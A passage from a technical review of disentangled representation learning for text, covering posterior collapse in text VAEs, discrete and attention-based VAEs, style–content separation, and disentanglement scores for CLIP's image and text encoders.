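- the β-VAE, with β set to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8;
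- the CCI-VAE, which penalises the distance between the KL term and a target C, so that the KL settles near C instead of falling towards zero;
- the MAT-VAE, which combines a weak KL penalty with a term that encourages sparse representations, in which only a few coordinates are far from zero for any given sentence.

Zhang and colleagues used only β values below 1, whereas the β-VAE separated factors in images with values above 1. They chose low values to avoid posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives almost the same output for every input and the decoder ignores the representation.

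### Why the decoder can do without the representation

The ordinary VAE collapsed on both corpora. Its KL on YNOC was 0.02, and on average only 0.4 of its four coordinates were active. A coordinate counted as active if the encoder's mean for it had a variance above 0.01 across sentences.

A short calculation shows why. Choosing among n equally likely options takes ln n nats of information, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A YNOC sentence involves five independent choices:

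| Choice | Options | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 10 | 2.30 |
| Name | 40 | 3.69 |
| Occupation | 20 | 3.00 |
| City | 30 | 3.40 |
| Template | 3 | 1.10 |
| Whole sentence | 720,000 | 13.49 |

A decoder that has learned the templates and word lists but receives no information about the particular sentence can at best give each sentence a probability of 1 in 720,000, which corresponds to a reconstruction loss of 13.49. The ordinary VAE's loss was 13.48, so its decoder had learned the corpus almost perfectly without using the representation.

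With β = 1, each nat of information in the representation lowers the reconstruction loss by at most one nat and raises the KL by at least one. The sum of the two, which the VAE is trained to minimize, cannot fall below about 13.49. The collapsed model, which ignored the representation, reached 13.50, so collapse was practically the best solution.

In early image VAEs, the decoder predicted each pixel from the representation alone, so it could not draw a coherent shape unless the representation encoded the shape's position. Storing a few nats of information about position improves the prediction of many pixels at once, which reduces the reconstruction loss by much more than it increases the KL term. A YNOC factor determines little more than a single word, so storing it reduces the reconstruction loss by no more than it increases the KL term.

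Bowman and colleagues had already attributed the problem to the decoder. They noted that image VAEs had much weaker decoders, and that image models with LSTM decoders also did well without a representation of the whole picture. On the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus, their VAE had a total loss of 101, of which the KL was 2. This was slightly worse than a language model with no such representation, which had a loss of 100. When they withheld the previous words from both decoders, the VAE's KL rose to 15 and its total loss was 125, compared with 135 for the language model. Collapse is therefore common in text VAEs but not unique to text. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as a general VAE problem that is worst with powerful decoders or strongly correlated data.

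Lowering β keeps the representation in use but weakens the penalty that was supposed to separate the factors. The experiment therefore hardly tested the main finding from image models, that a strong enough penalty can produce axis-aligned separation. Even at β = 0.8, the KL on YNOC was only 1.39 nats, and the image setting of β = 4 would almost certainly have caused collapse.

### Few active coordinates and unstable scores

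The table gives averages over the five runs. A top-three place means that a model was among the best three of the nine on one of the six metrics.

| Model | KL, YNOC | Reconstruction loss, YNOC | Active coordinates, YNOC (of 4) | Top-three places, YNOC | Top-three places, POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | – | 8.87 | 4.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.02 | 13.48 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.2 | 4.25 | 9.72 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
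| β-VAE, β = 0.4 | 3.44 | 10.32 | 1.2 | 1 | 3 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.8 | 1.39 | 12.14 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| CCI-VAE, C = 5 | 5.00 | 9.51 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| CCI-VAE, C = 10 | 10.00 | 9.48 | 3.4 | 2 | 1 |
| MAT-VAE, β = 0.1 | 6.11 | 9.49 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| MAT-VAE, β = 0.01 | 15.38 | 7.12 | 3.2 | 7 | 1 |

The β-VAEs used about one coordinate on YNOC, yet the version with β = 0.2 had three top-three rankings. One coordinate cannot keep four factors apart, so a high rank for such a model is weak evidence of separation.

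The networks may have been too small, or the training too short. The plain autoencoder has no noise or penalty, and all four of its coordinates were active, but its reconstruction loss was still 8.87, equivalent to guessing among about 7,000 equally likely sentences. Even the best model, the sparser MAT-VAE, had a loss equivalent to guessing among about 1,200. Doubling the CCI-VAE's target from 5 to 10 nats lowered the loss by only 0.03, so the decoder used almost none of the extra capacity. A model that fails to store or recover most of a sentence's content cannot show whether text factors are separable.

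Zhang and colleagues report seven top-three places on YNOC for the MAT-VAE with β = 0.01, although six metrics allow at most six. They do not explain the figure. The column adds up to 18, the correct total for six metrics with three places each, so they may have assigned one place to the wrong model. The MAT-VAE's advantage is large either way, and they suggest that sparsity helps to separate factors.

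The same model earned only one place on POS, but it was not especially sparse there. On the Hoyer scale, which runs from 0 if all coordinates are equally large to 1 if only one is non-zero, it scored 0.43 on YNOC and 0.28 on POS, where the plain autoencoder scored 0.30. The POS result is therefore weak evidence against sparsity, though it shows that the training term did not reliably produce sparsity.

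The rankings are also unreliable, because differences between the models' average scores were small compared with the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues could not single out a best model, which they note agrees with Locatello and colleagues' results on images. Even the collapsed VAE, which had only 0.2 active coordinates out of eight on POS, took three top-three places, as many as any other model.

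Some of those places may reflect real information rather than chance. In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) examined 180 trained models and found that the 0.01 rule detects collapse well, but that collapsed coordinates can still contain readable information about the factors. A random forest can read a coordinate that varies by only a thousandth, even though the noise in the VAE would drown out such a small signal before it reached the decoder. Scores on the metrics can therefore rise because of information that the model cannot use.

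Zhang and colleagues also found that the metrics disagreed with one another. They recommend trying Z-diff first on text because it agreed best with the others overall, but it can give a perfect score to mixed factors. Metrics also disagree in newer image experiments. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), DIP-VAE-II ranks first on DCI and the FactorVAE score, while the β-VAE ranks first on the mutual information gap and SAP. In *From Core to Detail* (2026), the mutual information gap and DCI give different models higher scores on Shapes3D, and a β-VAE's FactorVAE score varied widely between seeds, at 0.83 with a spread of 0.15.

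### How the decoder receives the representation

In the main experiments, the representation set only the decoder's starting memory. Zhang and colleagues compared this with three other methods, using CCI-VAEs to hold the KL divergence roughly constant.

| Where the representation enters the decoder | Active coordinates, YNOC (of 4) | Active coordinates, POS (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting memory | 1.2 | 2.2 |
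| Every step, alongside the previous word | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Every step, without the previous word | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Supplying the representation at every step activated the most coordinates, and Zhang and colleagues report that it can greatly improve the disentanglement scores. Using both routes was no better. Withholding the previous words did not encourage separation, though the researchers had expected it to do so by forcing the decoder to rely on the representation.

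The YNOC half of this comparison has a serious limitation. The target KL was 1.5 nats, less than the information in any of the four factors. Even the year, the smallest, requires 2.30 nats. The template is most useful to a decoder without the previous words, because it determines whether the next word should be a name, a year or something else. The city does not help the decoder guess the name, because the two vary independently. The template takes 1.10 nats, so it could have filled most of the representation, leaving little about the four factors that the metrics score. The POS comparison is less constrained, with a target of 5.5 nats.

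### Classification and interpolation

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether separation helps with a practical task. They trained larger VAEs, with 512 numbers in the LSTM's memory and 32 coordinates, on two collections of real text. DBpedia has 14 classes of encyclopedia entry, and Yahoo Question has 10 topics. They then froze the encoders and trained a classifier on the representations. The MAT-VAE with β = 0.01 was the most accurate on both datasets. On DBpedia, the four models ranked in the same order by accuracy as by their top-three counts on YNOC.

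Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that disentangled representations are easier to classify, though they allow that sparsity may also have contributed. The evidence is indirect. Real text has no known factors, so they could not measure separation in the models they used for classification. The ranking came from much smaller models trained on different data, and it matches the results on YNOC but not on POS, where the ordinary VAE had more top-three places than the MAT-VAE. A simpler explanation is that a weak KL penalty lets more information through, which helps a classifier whether or not the factors are separate.

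In the interpolation test, Zhang and colleagues examined how the decoder's output changes with the representation. They used the sequences of four letters from the toy comparison, rather than YNOC or POS, and an LSTM with a memory of just 16 numbers. Starting from the representation of one sequence, they changed one coordinate at a time until they reached that of another, decoding at each step. They compared a hand-built representation with the two VAEs that scored highest on Z-diff and on the mutual information gap.

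| Coordinate changed | Hand-built representation | Best on Z-diff (β-VAE, β = 0.4) | Best on mutual information gap (MAT-VAE, β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | first letter changes | first letter changes | first and second letters change |
| 2nd | second letter changes | no change | no change |
| 3rd | third letter changes | no change | no change |
| 4th | fourth letter changes | no change | no change |

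The β-VAE's output changed from A12 B14 C14 D12 to A4 B14 C14 D12. Two random sequences would share their last three letters only once in 8,000 times, so the decoder was probably filling in those letters without information about them. It always chose the most likely next letter, so without that information it would produce the same letters each time. The MAT-VAE varied two letters, but both changed with the same coordinate. The best scores available went to models that could not control most of the sequence.

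Bosc and Vincent (2020) had already found a likely reason in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?* They compared LSTM VAEs with an ordinary LSTM language model at each position in a sentence, using news articles, reviews and questions. The VAEs' advantage was concentrated in the first few words and near the end, so the representation mostly stored the opening words and the length. Modified training had prevented complete collapse, but a model forced to store something can do so by copying the beginning of the sentence. Their decoder received the representation at every step, so supplying it that way does not by itself solve the problem.

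Bosc and Vincent found that other changes helped: an encoder that ignores word order, a decoder that uses a single word distribution for all positions, and a pretrained language model as the encoder. These variants stored less information about the first word and sentence length, and their representations predicted topic or sentiment better. The bias towards the first words therefore depends on the architecture as well as the text.

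### Larger networks and newer architectures

Size does not explain everything. In *On the Effect of Isotropy on VAE Representations of Text*, Zhang, Buntine and Shareghi (2022) trained LSTM VAEs with 32 coordinates on DBpedia and Yahoo Question, feeding the representation to the decoder at every step and fixing the KL at 5, 15 or 50. With a KL of 5 on DBpedia, only 4 of the standard VAE's coordinates were active. The standard VAE classified text less accurately than a plain autoencoder at all three settings. The 2021 classification test did not include that baseline. When they forced all coordinates to have the same spread, all 32 became active and accuracy usually rose, in some cases above the autoencoder's. They did not measure whether this also separated the factors.

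More information in the representation also made the generated text less coherent. *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) reports that text VAEs with a low KL wrote plausible but repetitive sentences, while those with a high KL wrote varied but incoherent ones. This held across three ways of generating the text.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the YNOC and POS experiments with transformers. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* lists about 50 studies of language autoencoders, none of which repeats them. Researchers have scored the same kinds of VAE on other text, such as Yelp reviews in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2021). Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2020) report in *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural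 choice* that a VAE built from modified transformers separated verbs, subjects and objects without labels, which is an early hint that architecture matters.

Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a modern repeat in *LangVAE and LangSpace*, where they built VAEs from pretrained transformers. They combined three encoders (BERT, Flan-T5 and Stella) with four decoders (GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral) of up to 7 billion parameters. They kept the pretrained models fixed and trained only the parts that connect them through a 128-coordinate representation. They used about 12,500 natural sentences that explain scientific facts, such as "animals require food for survival".

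Z-diff ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 across the combinations, and informativeness from 0.34 to 0.49. Neither using larger decoders nor giving the encoder labels for the words' semantic roles consistently improved the scores. These scores are not directly comparable with the 99% that the β-VAE reached on dSprites, because the factors differ and natural sentences are much harder to describe with a few labels. Carvalho and colleagues evaluated the models on only 200 sentences and report one result per combination, with no spread over seeds. They do not report the mutual information gap or DCI disentanglement, which penalize mixing of factors more heavily. Their results therefore leave open whether a modern text VAE would separate the four YNOC factors.

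## Autoencoders redesigned for language

Zhang and colleagues concluded by proposing sparser representations and decoders that depend more on the representation. Other researchers were adapting the VAE to text. Some gave it discrete variables, some took the factors from grammar or the structure of dictionary definitions, and some used attention to put different phrases in different parts of the representation. A larger number of researchers set an easier goal and split the representation into two blocks, one for style and one for content.

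### A textual counterpart of dSprites

The master's thesis *Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing (NLP) using Variational Autoencoders (VAE)* (M'Charrak, 2018) introduced dSentences, a dataset of sentences modelled on dSprites. M'Charrak listed verbs with suitable objects by hand, such as "eat" with "fruit". A script then combined each pair with every value of eight other factors and applied English grammar rules to produce sentences like "I will be eating the fruit."

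| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Verb and object | 1,100 pairs |
| Number of the object | singular, plural |
| Sentence type | statement, question |
| Gender | male, female |
| Number of the subject | singular, plural |
| Person | first, second, third |
| Negation | affirmative, negative |
| Tense | past, present, future |
| Verb form | progressive ("eating"), not progressive |

M'Charrak gives the total as 576,000 sentences, which is the figure for 1,000 verb–object pairs. With 1,100 pairs it would be 633,600.

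The labels vary independently, but a reader cannot recover all of them from the sentences. Person, number and gender have twelve combinations, and English has only six pronouns for them. Only "he" and "she" show gender, so a reader can tell the gender in one sentence out of six. Even a perfect model could not score above about 0.17 for gender on the mutual information gap. A reader also cannot tell whether "you" is singular or plural. dSprites has a milder version of this problem, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn. M'Charrak lists both gender and the two meanings of "you" among the dataset's drawbacks.

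M'Charrak trained two kinds of β-VAE on these sentences, one with the usual continuous coordinates and one with discrete variables. Recurrent networks tended not to use the representation, so most experiments used simpler feedforward and convolutional networks. The continuous version got its best disentanglement score at β = 5. It did not learn the verb–object pair or the object's number at any of the three settings where M'Charrak tracked each factor. The discrete version learned both at β = 0.5 and reconstructed sentences better than a plain autoencoder. M'Charrak concludes that a discrete model can avoid the usual trade-off between reconstruction and disentanglement. But the discrete version got its best disentanglement score at β = 10, where it reconstructed sentences about as poorly as the plain autoencoder, or worse.

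The discrete version could also mix factors in a new way. One of its variables had about 1,100 possible values, to make room for the verb–object pairs. The other eight factors have only 576 combinations, so this variable could store all eight. At β = 5, it contained information about nearly every factor.

Another of M'Charrak's tests shows that counting correct words can be a misleading measure of success. Scrambling the representation before decoding made it useless, yet the share of correct words stayed fairly high because words such as "the" occur in every sentence.

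### Discrete variables for discrete factors

Mercatali and Freitas make the fullest case for discrete variables in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*. They argue that continuous coordinates may suit images but not the discrete factors of language. For instance, a bell curve doesn't naturally divide into three separate values for three tenses.

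Discrete variables are harder to train. A VAE learns by gradient descent, which needs to know how a slight change in the encoder would affect the output. If the model picks one of three tenses at random, a slight change in the probabilities usually changes nothing, and occasionally it switches the tense altogether. Mercatali and Freitas use a standard solution, the Gumbel-Softmax trick. The encoder outputs a probability π for each value, and the model computes

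```
y_i  =  exp( (log π_i + g_i) / τ )  /  Σ_j exp( (log π_j + g_j) / τ )
```

Here g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. Choosing the value with the largest log π + g is equivalent to drawing a value with probabilities π. The formula replaces that abrupt choice with a smooth one. Suppose the encoder gives past, present and future the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5. At τ = 1, y is (0.57, 0.40, 0.04), a blend of tenses. At τ = 0.1, it is (0.97, 0.03, 0.00), almost a definite choice of the past. Both change smoothly with π, so the encoder can learn.

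Mercatali and Freitas also change the objective for their model, DCTC. They split the KL penalty into the same parts as the β-TCVAE, but replace the penalty on total correlation with γ · |total correlation − C|. They set γ to 50 and raise C from 0 to 30 during training, to prevent posterior collapse. However, nine discrete variables with the sizes in the table cannot have a total correlation above ln 576, or 6.4 nats. Once C exceeds that limit, the penalty as written can only be lowered by making the variables more dependent on one another, which is the opposite of its stated purpose. Either the code differs from the formula, or DCTC's results come from something else.

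Mercatali and Freitas ran the comparison with LSTM networks on 600,000 sentences from Yelp reviews and a version of dSentences that they describe as having 37,000 sentences. They used language-processing software to extract five factors, such as tense and negation, from the Yelp sentences. They also changed one variable at a time, decoded the result, and counted a factor as separated only if it changed while all the other factors stayed the same.

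| Model | Variables | Factors separated, dSentences (of 9) | Z-diff, dSentences | Mutual information gap, dSentences | Mutual information gap, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | continuous | 4 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| CCI-VAE | continuous | 6 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| β-TCVAE | continuous | 6 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| FactorVAE | continuous | 7 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| VQ-VAE | discrete | 2 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
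| JointVAE | both | 4 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| DCTC | discrete | 8 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

DCTC did best overall, separating every factor except verb form, which no model separated. But the table does not show that discrete variables are better in themselves, because the VQ-VAE, which replaces each representation with the nearest entry in a learned list, is fully discrete and did worst. FactorVAE, a continuous model that penalises total correlation, came second in the decoding test.

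Mercatali and Freitas gave DCTC nine variables, each with the correct number of values for its factor, and they attribute its success partly to this information. The continuous models had the correct number of coordinates, but a coordinate cannot specify how many values a factor has. Nobody could supply these numbers for ordinary text, because the list of factors is itself unknown. The numbers also don't fully identify the factors, since six of the nine have two values and negation cannot be distinguished from gender on that basis. Mercatali and Freitas report a single figure per model, without the spread over random seeds, which was large for image models.

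The results are nevertheless more encouraging than those on YNOC and POS. Continuous models from image research separated four to seven of the nine factors here. Grammatical factors may be easier to separate because some of them affect several words at once, so storing them helps the decoder more than storing a name or a city does. For example, changing a statement to a question alters both the word order and the verb.

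In a last test, Mercatali and Freitas subtracted the representations of negative sentences from those of affirmative ones and added the difference to the representation of a new negative sentence. This works if negation has a consistent direction, so it requires only subspace separation, not separate coordinates. With DCTC, the decoded sentence was affirmative 94% of the time on dSentences and 96% on Yelp. DAAE, an autoencoder trained to repair corrupted sentences rather than to separate factors, reached 93% and 92%. Changing tense succeeded less often, at 73% and 65% for DCTC and 56% and 52% for DAAE.

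### Factors from dictionary definitions

Grammar supplies ready-made factors but covers little of what a sentence means. *Learning Disentangled Representations for Natural Language Definitions* (Carvalho, Mercatali et al., 2022) looked for factors of meaning in dictionary definitions, which have an unusually regular structure. In "english poets who lived in the lake district", "poets" is the general category, "english" a quality, "who lived" an event and "in the lake district" its location. Software labelled these roles in about two million definitions from WordNet, Wiktionary and Wikipedia. The researchers then grouped related roles into four to seven factors.

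They compared three ways of training. The first used no labels. The second also required the model to reconstruct the roles. The third, a conditional VAE, gave the decoder the roles as an additional input. They applied each to an LSTM and to Optimus, a transformer VAE. With Optimus, the conditional version beat the unlabelled one on six of eight metrics for Wiktionary and Wikipedia, and they report an average improvement of 81%.

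That percentage is misleading because some of the scores are close to zero. On Wikipedia, the mutual information gap rose from 0.010 to 0.033. The DCI disentanglement score rose from 0.0024 to 0.0060 (Carvalho and colleagues report these values multiplied by ten). Z-diff, which tolerates mixing, rose from 0.51 to 0.64. The labels therefore made the factors easier to recognise in the representation but did not give each factor its own coordinate.

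Carvalho and colleagues point to the roles' dependence on one another as a likely reason for the low scores. For example, a definition can give the time of an event only if it mentions an event. A model that represents this dependence scores lower on metrics that reward one independent coordinate per factor. The decoded text looked better than the scores suggested. Changing one variable turned "a flying creature" into "a flying animal" and then "a flying insect", so the category changed while the quality, "flying", stayed the same. But they concede that such improvements did not clearly correlate with the metrics.

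The researchers also used the LSTM version to test whether the role labels help a model write definitions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the correct words better. On WordNet, a model without a VAE scored 88.59, the unlabelled VAE 80.36 and the VAE trained to reconstruct roles 80.27. Almost all the improvement came from using a VAE, and on Wikipedia the role labels made the result slightly worse.

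### Separating subjects, verbs and objects without labels

Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah, in *Towards Unsupervised Content Disentanglement in Sentence Representations via Syntactic Roles* (2021), changed the architecture instead of adding labels. Their attention-driven VAE (ADVAE) adapts the transformer used for machine translation. A translation model uses attention to gather information from groups of words in one language and distribute it over a sentence in another. ADVAE gathers information into a fixed set of four or eight vector slots, then decodes them back into the original sentence. The researchers hoped that phrases that vary independently would end up in different slots.

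They trained it on 90,000 short English sentences. To test it, they replaced the contents of one slot with random values, decoded again, and used a parser to check whether the subject, verb, direct object or prepositional object had changed. For each role, they estimated the probability that changing each slot would change that role, then subtracted the second-highest probability from the highest. They added up these differences for the four roles, so a perfect score would be 4. They also counted how many different slots had the highest probability for at least one role. The values below are for β = 0.4, averaged over five runs.

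| Model | Sum of the gaps (of 4) | Different slots or coordinates that came first (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 1.28 | 1.4 |
| ADVAE, four slots | 0.81 | 3.0 |
| ADVAE, eight slots | 0.63 | 2.8 |

The ordinary VAE has the higher sum because one of its coordinates often had the strongest effect on several roles. ADVAE assigned the subject and the verb to different slots but kept the two kinds of object together. It learned this separation by groups of coordinates without labels, but the separation is weak. A sum of 0.81 means an average gap of only 0.20 per role, so other slots were often nearly as likely to change the same phrase.

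English word order may explain some of the result. Felhi and colleagues also used a similar score to examine which words each slot attended to in the encoder. ADVAE scored between 1.30 and 1.46, and a rule that guesses each role from its usual position in the sentence scored 0.98.

Felhi and colleagues identify a more basic difficulty, which they call co-adaptation. The model treats its slots as independent, but a sentence has to be coherent. If a new subject is plural, the verb has to change too, and a verb like "eat" limits the possible objects. The decoder therefore adjusts one phrase to suit another, which makes the factors look mixed even if the slots are separate. They tried a hierarchical version in which slots could depend on one another, but it did not solve the problem. On Yelp reviews, whose sentences are more varied, ADVAE kept its advantage over the ordinary VAE, but the scores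 were much lower.

### Style and content as two blocks

Most work on separating factors in text has had the more practical aim of changing a sentence's style while keeping its content. The encoder produces one vector for style and one for content, and a decoder combines the style vector of one sentence with the content vector of another. In practice "style" often means sentiment, because reviews come with ratings that serve as labels. These methods do not try to separate the many factors within the content vector. When Mercatali and Freitas tested two of them on dSentences, each separated only three of the nine factors.

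Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, start from a measure of how far the two blocks are from an ideal split. Write x for the sentence, y for its style label, s for the style vector and c for the content vector. Training minimises

```
I(s; c)  −  I(x; c)  −  I(s; y)
```

where I is mutual information. The first term penalises any information that the two vectors share. The second rewards a content vector that preserves the sentence, and the third rewards a style vector that predicts the label. The labels are necessary because, without them, the formula treats the two blocks alike and nothing determines which one should hold the style.

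Mutual information between long vectors is difficult to compute, so Cheng and colleagues replace each term with a bound. For the two terms that should be large they use lower bounds, which improve as one network gets better at rebuilding the sentence from c and another at predicting the label from s. For the term that should be small they derive an upper bound from a batch of sentences:

```
I(s; c)  ≤  average over j of [ log p(s_j | c_j)  −  average over k of log p(s_j | c_k) ]
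```

The first part measures how well a sentence's content vector predicts that sentence's style vector, and the second measures how well the content vectors of randomly chosen sentences predict it. If content and style are independent, the two parts are equal and the bound is 0. Suppose there are two equally common styles, and one of them has a probability of 0.9 given the content vector. For a large batch, the first part averages −0.33 and the second −1.20, so the bound is 0.88 nats. The true mutual information is 0.37, and reducing the bound to zero would also remove this real dependence between content and style.

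The calculation requires p(s | c), which is unknown, so another network estimates it. Training alternates between that network and the encoder. The calculated value is a reliable upper bound only if the network's estimate is accurate. If the network fails to capture a dependence between content and style, the calculated value can fall to zero while the dependence remains.

Cheng and colleagues trained the model on 600,000 Yelp sentences, with 32 coordinates for style and 512 for content. They measured the distance between the vectors of positive and negative sentences, which should be large in the style block and small in the content block. They compared the model with a version without the upper bound, and with their own implementation of an earlier method from *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (John et al., 2019).

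| Method | Distance in the content block | Distance in the style block | Output with the intended sentiment | Overlap with the original sentence (self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues | 0.181 | 1.024 | 85.0% | 34.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues, without the bound | 0.217 | 0.996 | 79.1% | 27.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues, with the bound | 0.063 | 1.167 | 85.7% | 35.2 |

The bound reduced the distance in the content block by 71% and improved the generated text. The full method left only about a third as much distance as John and colleagues' method, but its sentences were barely better, so less leakage between the blocks does not by itself mean much better style transfer.

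In these experiments, "content" means whatever the sentiment label doesn't cover. With a negative style vector, "I enjoy it thoroughly!" became "I dislike it thoroughly." The two sentences are treated as having the same content in different styles, even though they have opposite meanings.

### Testing whether the blocks leak

John and colleagues used adversarial training and reported that style and content were "indeed disentangled". This method trains a classifier, the adversary, to predict the unwanted factor from a representation, and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. Even when the adversary does no better than chance, the representation may still contain the factor.

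Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to remove demographic information about writers from the representations inside text classifiers. They trained each encoder against an adversary, a second classifier that tried to predict that information from the representations. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training. But when they trained a new classifier on the finished representations of the same sentences, it recovered the information with accuracy well above chance, across several tasks, datasets and demographic properties. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary without removing the information.

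Their result does not directly measure leakage between style and content, but the same weakness applies to any method that relies on a network trained alongside the encoder, including the upper bound of Cheng and colleagues. The distances in the table are better evidence than the training objective because they do not rely on such a network. Even so, a new classifier might be able to tell two groups of 512-coordinate vectors apart when the distance between the groups is small. A convincing test would be to train several new sentiment probes on the content vectors after the encoder is finished, and compare their accuracy with guessing.

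Leakage can also come from the training data. Many newer methods learn from triplets of texts, in which two should have similar representations and the third a more distant one. *Learning Disentangled Representations of Texts with Application to Biomedical Abstracts* (2018) used triplets to learn a separate representation for each aspect of a document, and these improved document retrieval. But if the texts in a triplet differ in both style and content, a model can use content to decide which belong together. *StyleDistance* (2025) addresses this by using a large language model to write near-exact paraphrases in controlled styles. Content then stays almost constant while style varies, much as dSprites images can show a heart at different sizes in the same position.

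### From new autoencoders to existing language models

*Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* shows that much of this research is still about style. More than a third of the studies in its main table list sentiment among their attributes. The survey also covers VAEs that use pretrained transformers, such as LangVAE. It warns that better disentanglement does not always lead to better text, and that researchers often judge control over the output with pretrained classifiers that have their own biases.

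Some researchers look for separate factors inside an existing model instead of training a new autoencoder. *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021) leaves the weights of BERT, a pretrained text encoder, unchanged and learns masks that switch off some of its weights or hidden units. The masks separated sentiment from genre in film reviews, toxicity from dialect in tweets, and syntax from meaning. They performed as well as earlier methods based on VAEs and adversarial training, and often better. The masks need training for each factor, so this is not unsupervised separation, but the results suggest that a model trained only to predict text already partly separates some factors.

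Sparse autoencoders, the newest family in the survey, also work on existing language models. A sparse autoencoder expands a model's internal representation into many more coordinates rather than compressing it, and only a few of those coordinates are active for any input. The survey describes the resulting features as axis-aligned and easy to interpret, and reports that researchers use them to change the sentiment or truthfulness of a model's output. Researchers have seldom applied sparse autoencoders to grammatical and other structural factors. Because these autoencoders train without labels, they also have the old problem that a feature may not match any factor a researcher has chosen.

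## The same factors in CLIP's image encoder and text encoder

Most comparisons between image models and text models involve different architectures, data and factors. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, removes some of these differences. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained together on the same image-caption pairs, and both produce vectors of the same length. Researchers can give a picture of a red cube to one encoder and the words "red cube" to the other, then score both vectors for the same two factors, color and shape.

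### How the two encoders learn

*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* describes the usual CLIP design. The image encoder is a vision transformer in which every image patch can exchange information with every other patch. The text encoder is also a transformer, but each token (a word or part of a word) can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. Each encoder condenses its input into a single vector.

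Training uses a contrastive loss. The model receives a batch of images with their captions and compares every image with every caption. If t is the vector of a caption and v the vector of an image, their similarity is the dot product t · v, and the model converts the similarities into probabilities:

```
                                exp( t · v )
p(caption | image)  =  ─────────────────────────────────
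                       sum of exp( t′ · v ) over captions t′
```

If the correct caption scores 5 and the only other caption scores 3, the correct one has a probability of 0.88. Training raises this probability, and also the probability of the correct image given each caption. The loss has no term for colour or shape, so representing colour lowers the loss only to the extent that it helps match images with captions.

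### Fluffy warplanes and straw bathtubs

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, wanted to test CLIP models on combinations that were absent from their training data. They paired 140 adjectives with the 1,000 object names of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and had a text-to-image model draw all 140,000 combinations. They then filtered the results in three steps:

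- People removed pictures that did not clearly show both the attribute and the object.
- A search removed any combination whose two words occurred in the same caption in several public datasets used to train CLIP models, even if the adjective described something else.
- A second search removed pictures that closely resembled images in those datasets.

About 21,000 combinations passed the filters, including a fluffy warplane and a straw bathtub, with about 60,000 pictures. The researchers called the dataset ImageNet-AO, for "attribute" and "object". OpenAI's training data is private, so the filters cannot guarantee that the combinations are new to OpenAI's models.

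The filters also left only 20,364 of the possible combinations of 87 adjectives and 663 objects (35%), according to an appendix. Whether a combination was kept depended on both of its words, so adjective and object are probably not independent in this dataset, although the separation scores are calculated as if they were.

To measure compositional generalization, Abbasi and colleagues had each model match each picture to one of the roughly 21,000 candidate combinations. They wrote 80 captions for every candidate and averaged the captions' vectors. The best model was right 70.9% of the time, and OpenAI's models scored between 46% and 52%.

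### The text encoder scores higher

Abbasi and colleagues treated the adjective and the object as two factors when computing the separation scores. They used Z-diff, the three DCI scores and an explicitness score, which measures how well a simple classifier can predict each factor's value from the whole vector. The table gives the approximate ranges in their plots, where each point is one CLIP model.

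| Score | Image encoders | Text encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Z-diff | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Explicitness | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.50 |
| DCI completeness | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.14 |

The text encoders did better than the image encoders on every measure, including DCI informativeness. CLIP models whose text encoders separated the factors better also tended to have image encoders that separated them better.

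Neither encoder comes close to axis-aligned separation. With two factors, a coordinate has a disentanglement score of 0.5 if it contributes about 89% to one factor and 11% to the other. A score of 0.2 means a split of 76% and 24%. Completeness is even lower. A factor spread evenly over about 300 coordinates of a 768-coordinate vector, a common length for CLIP, would score 0.14. Some spreading is unavoidable, since 663 kinds of object are unlikely to fit on one coordinate. The text encoders' near-perfect Z-diff scores are less informative, because guessing between two factors already gives 0.5 and an encoder can mix factors and still score well.

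Another of their tests does not depend on the axes. If the vectors are sums of an adjective part and an object part, they should occupy relatively few dimensions, and Abbasi and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on ImageNet-AO did use a smaller share of their dimensions. But such sums can fill 1 + 86 + 662 = 749 dimensions, which does not restrict vectors of 512 coordinates and hardly restricts vectors of 768. The test also favors models with longer vectors, because it divides by the number of coordinates.

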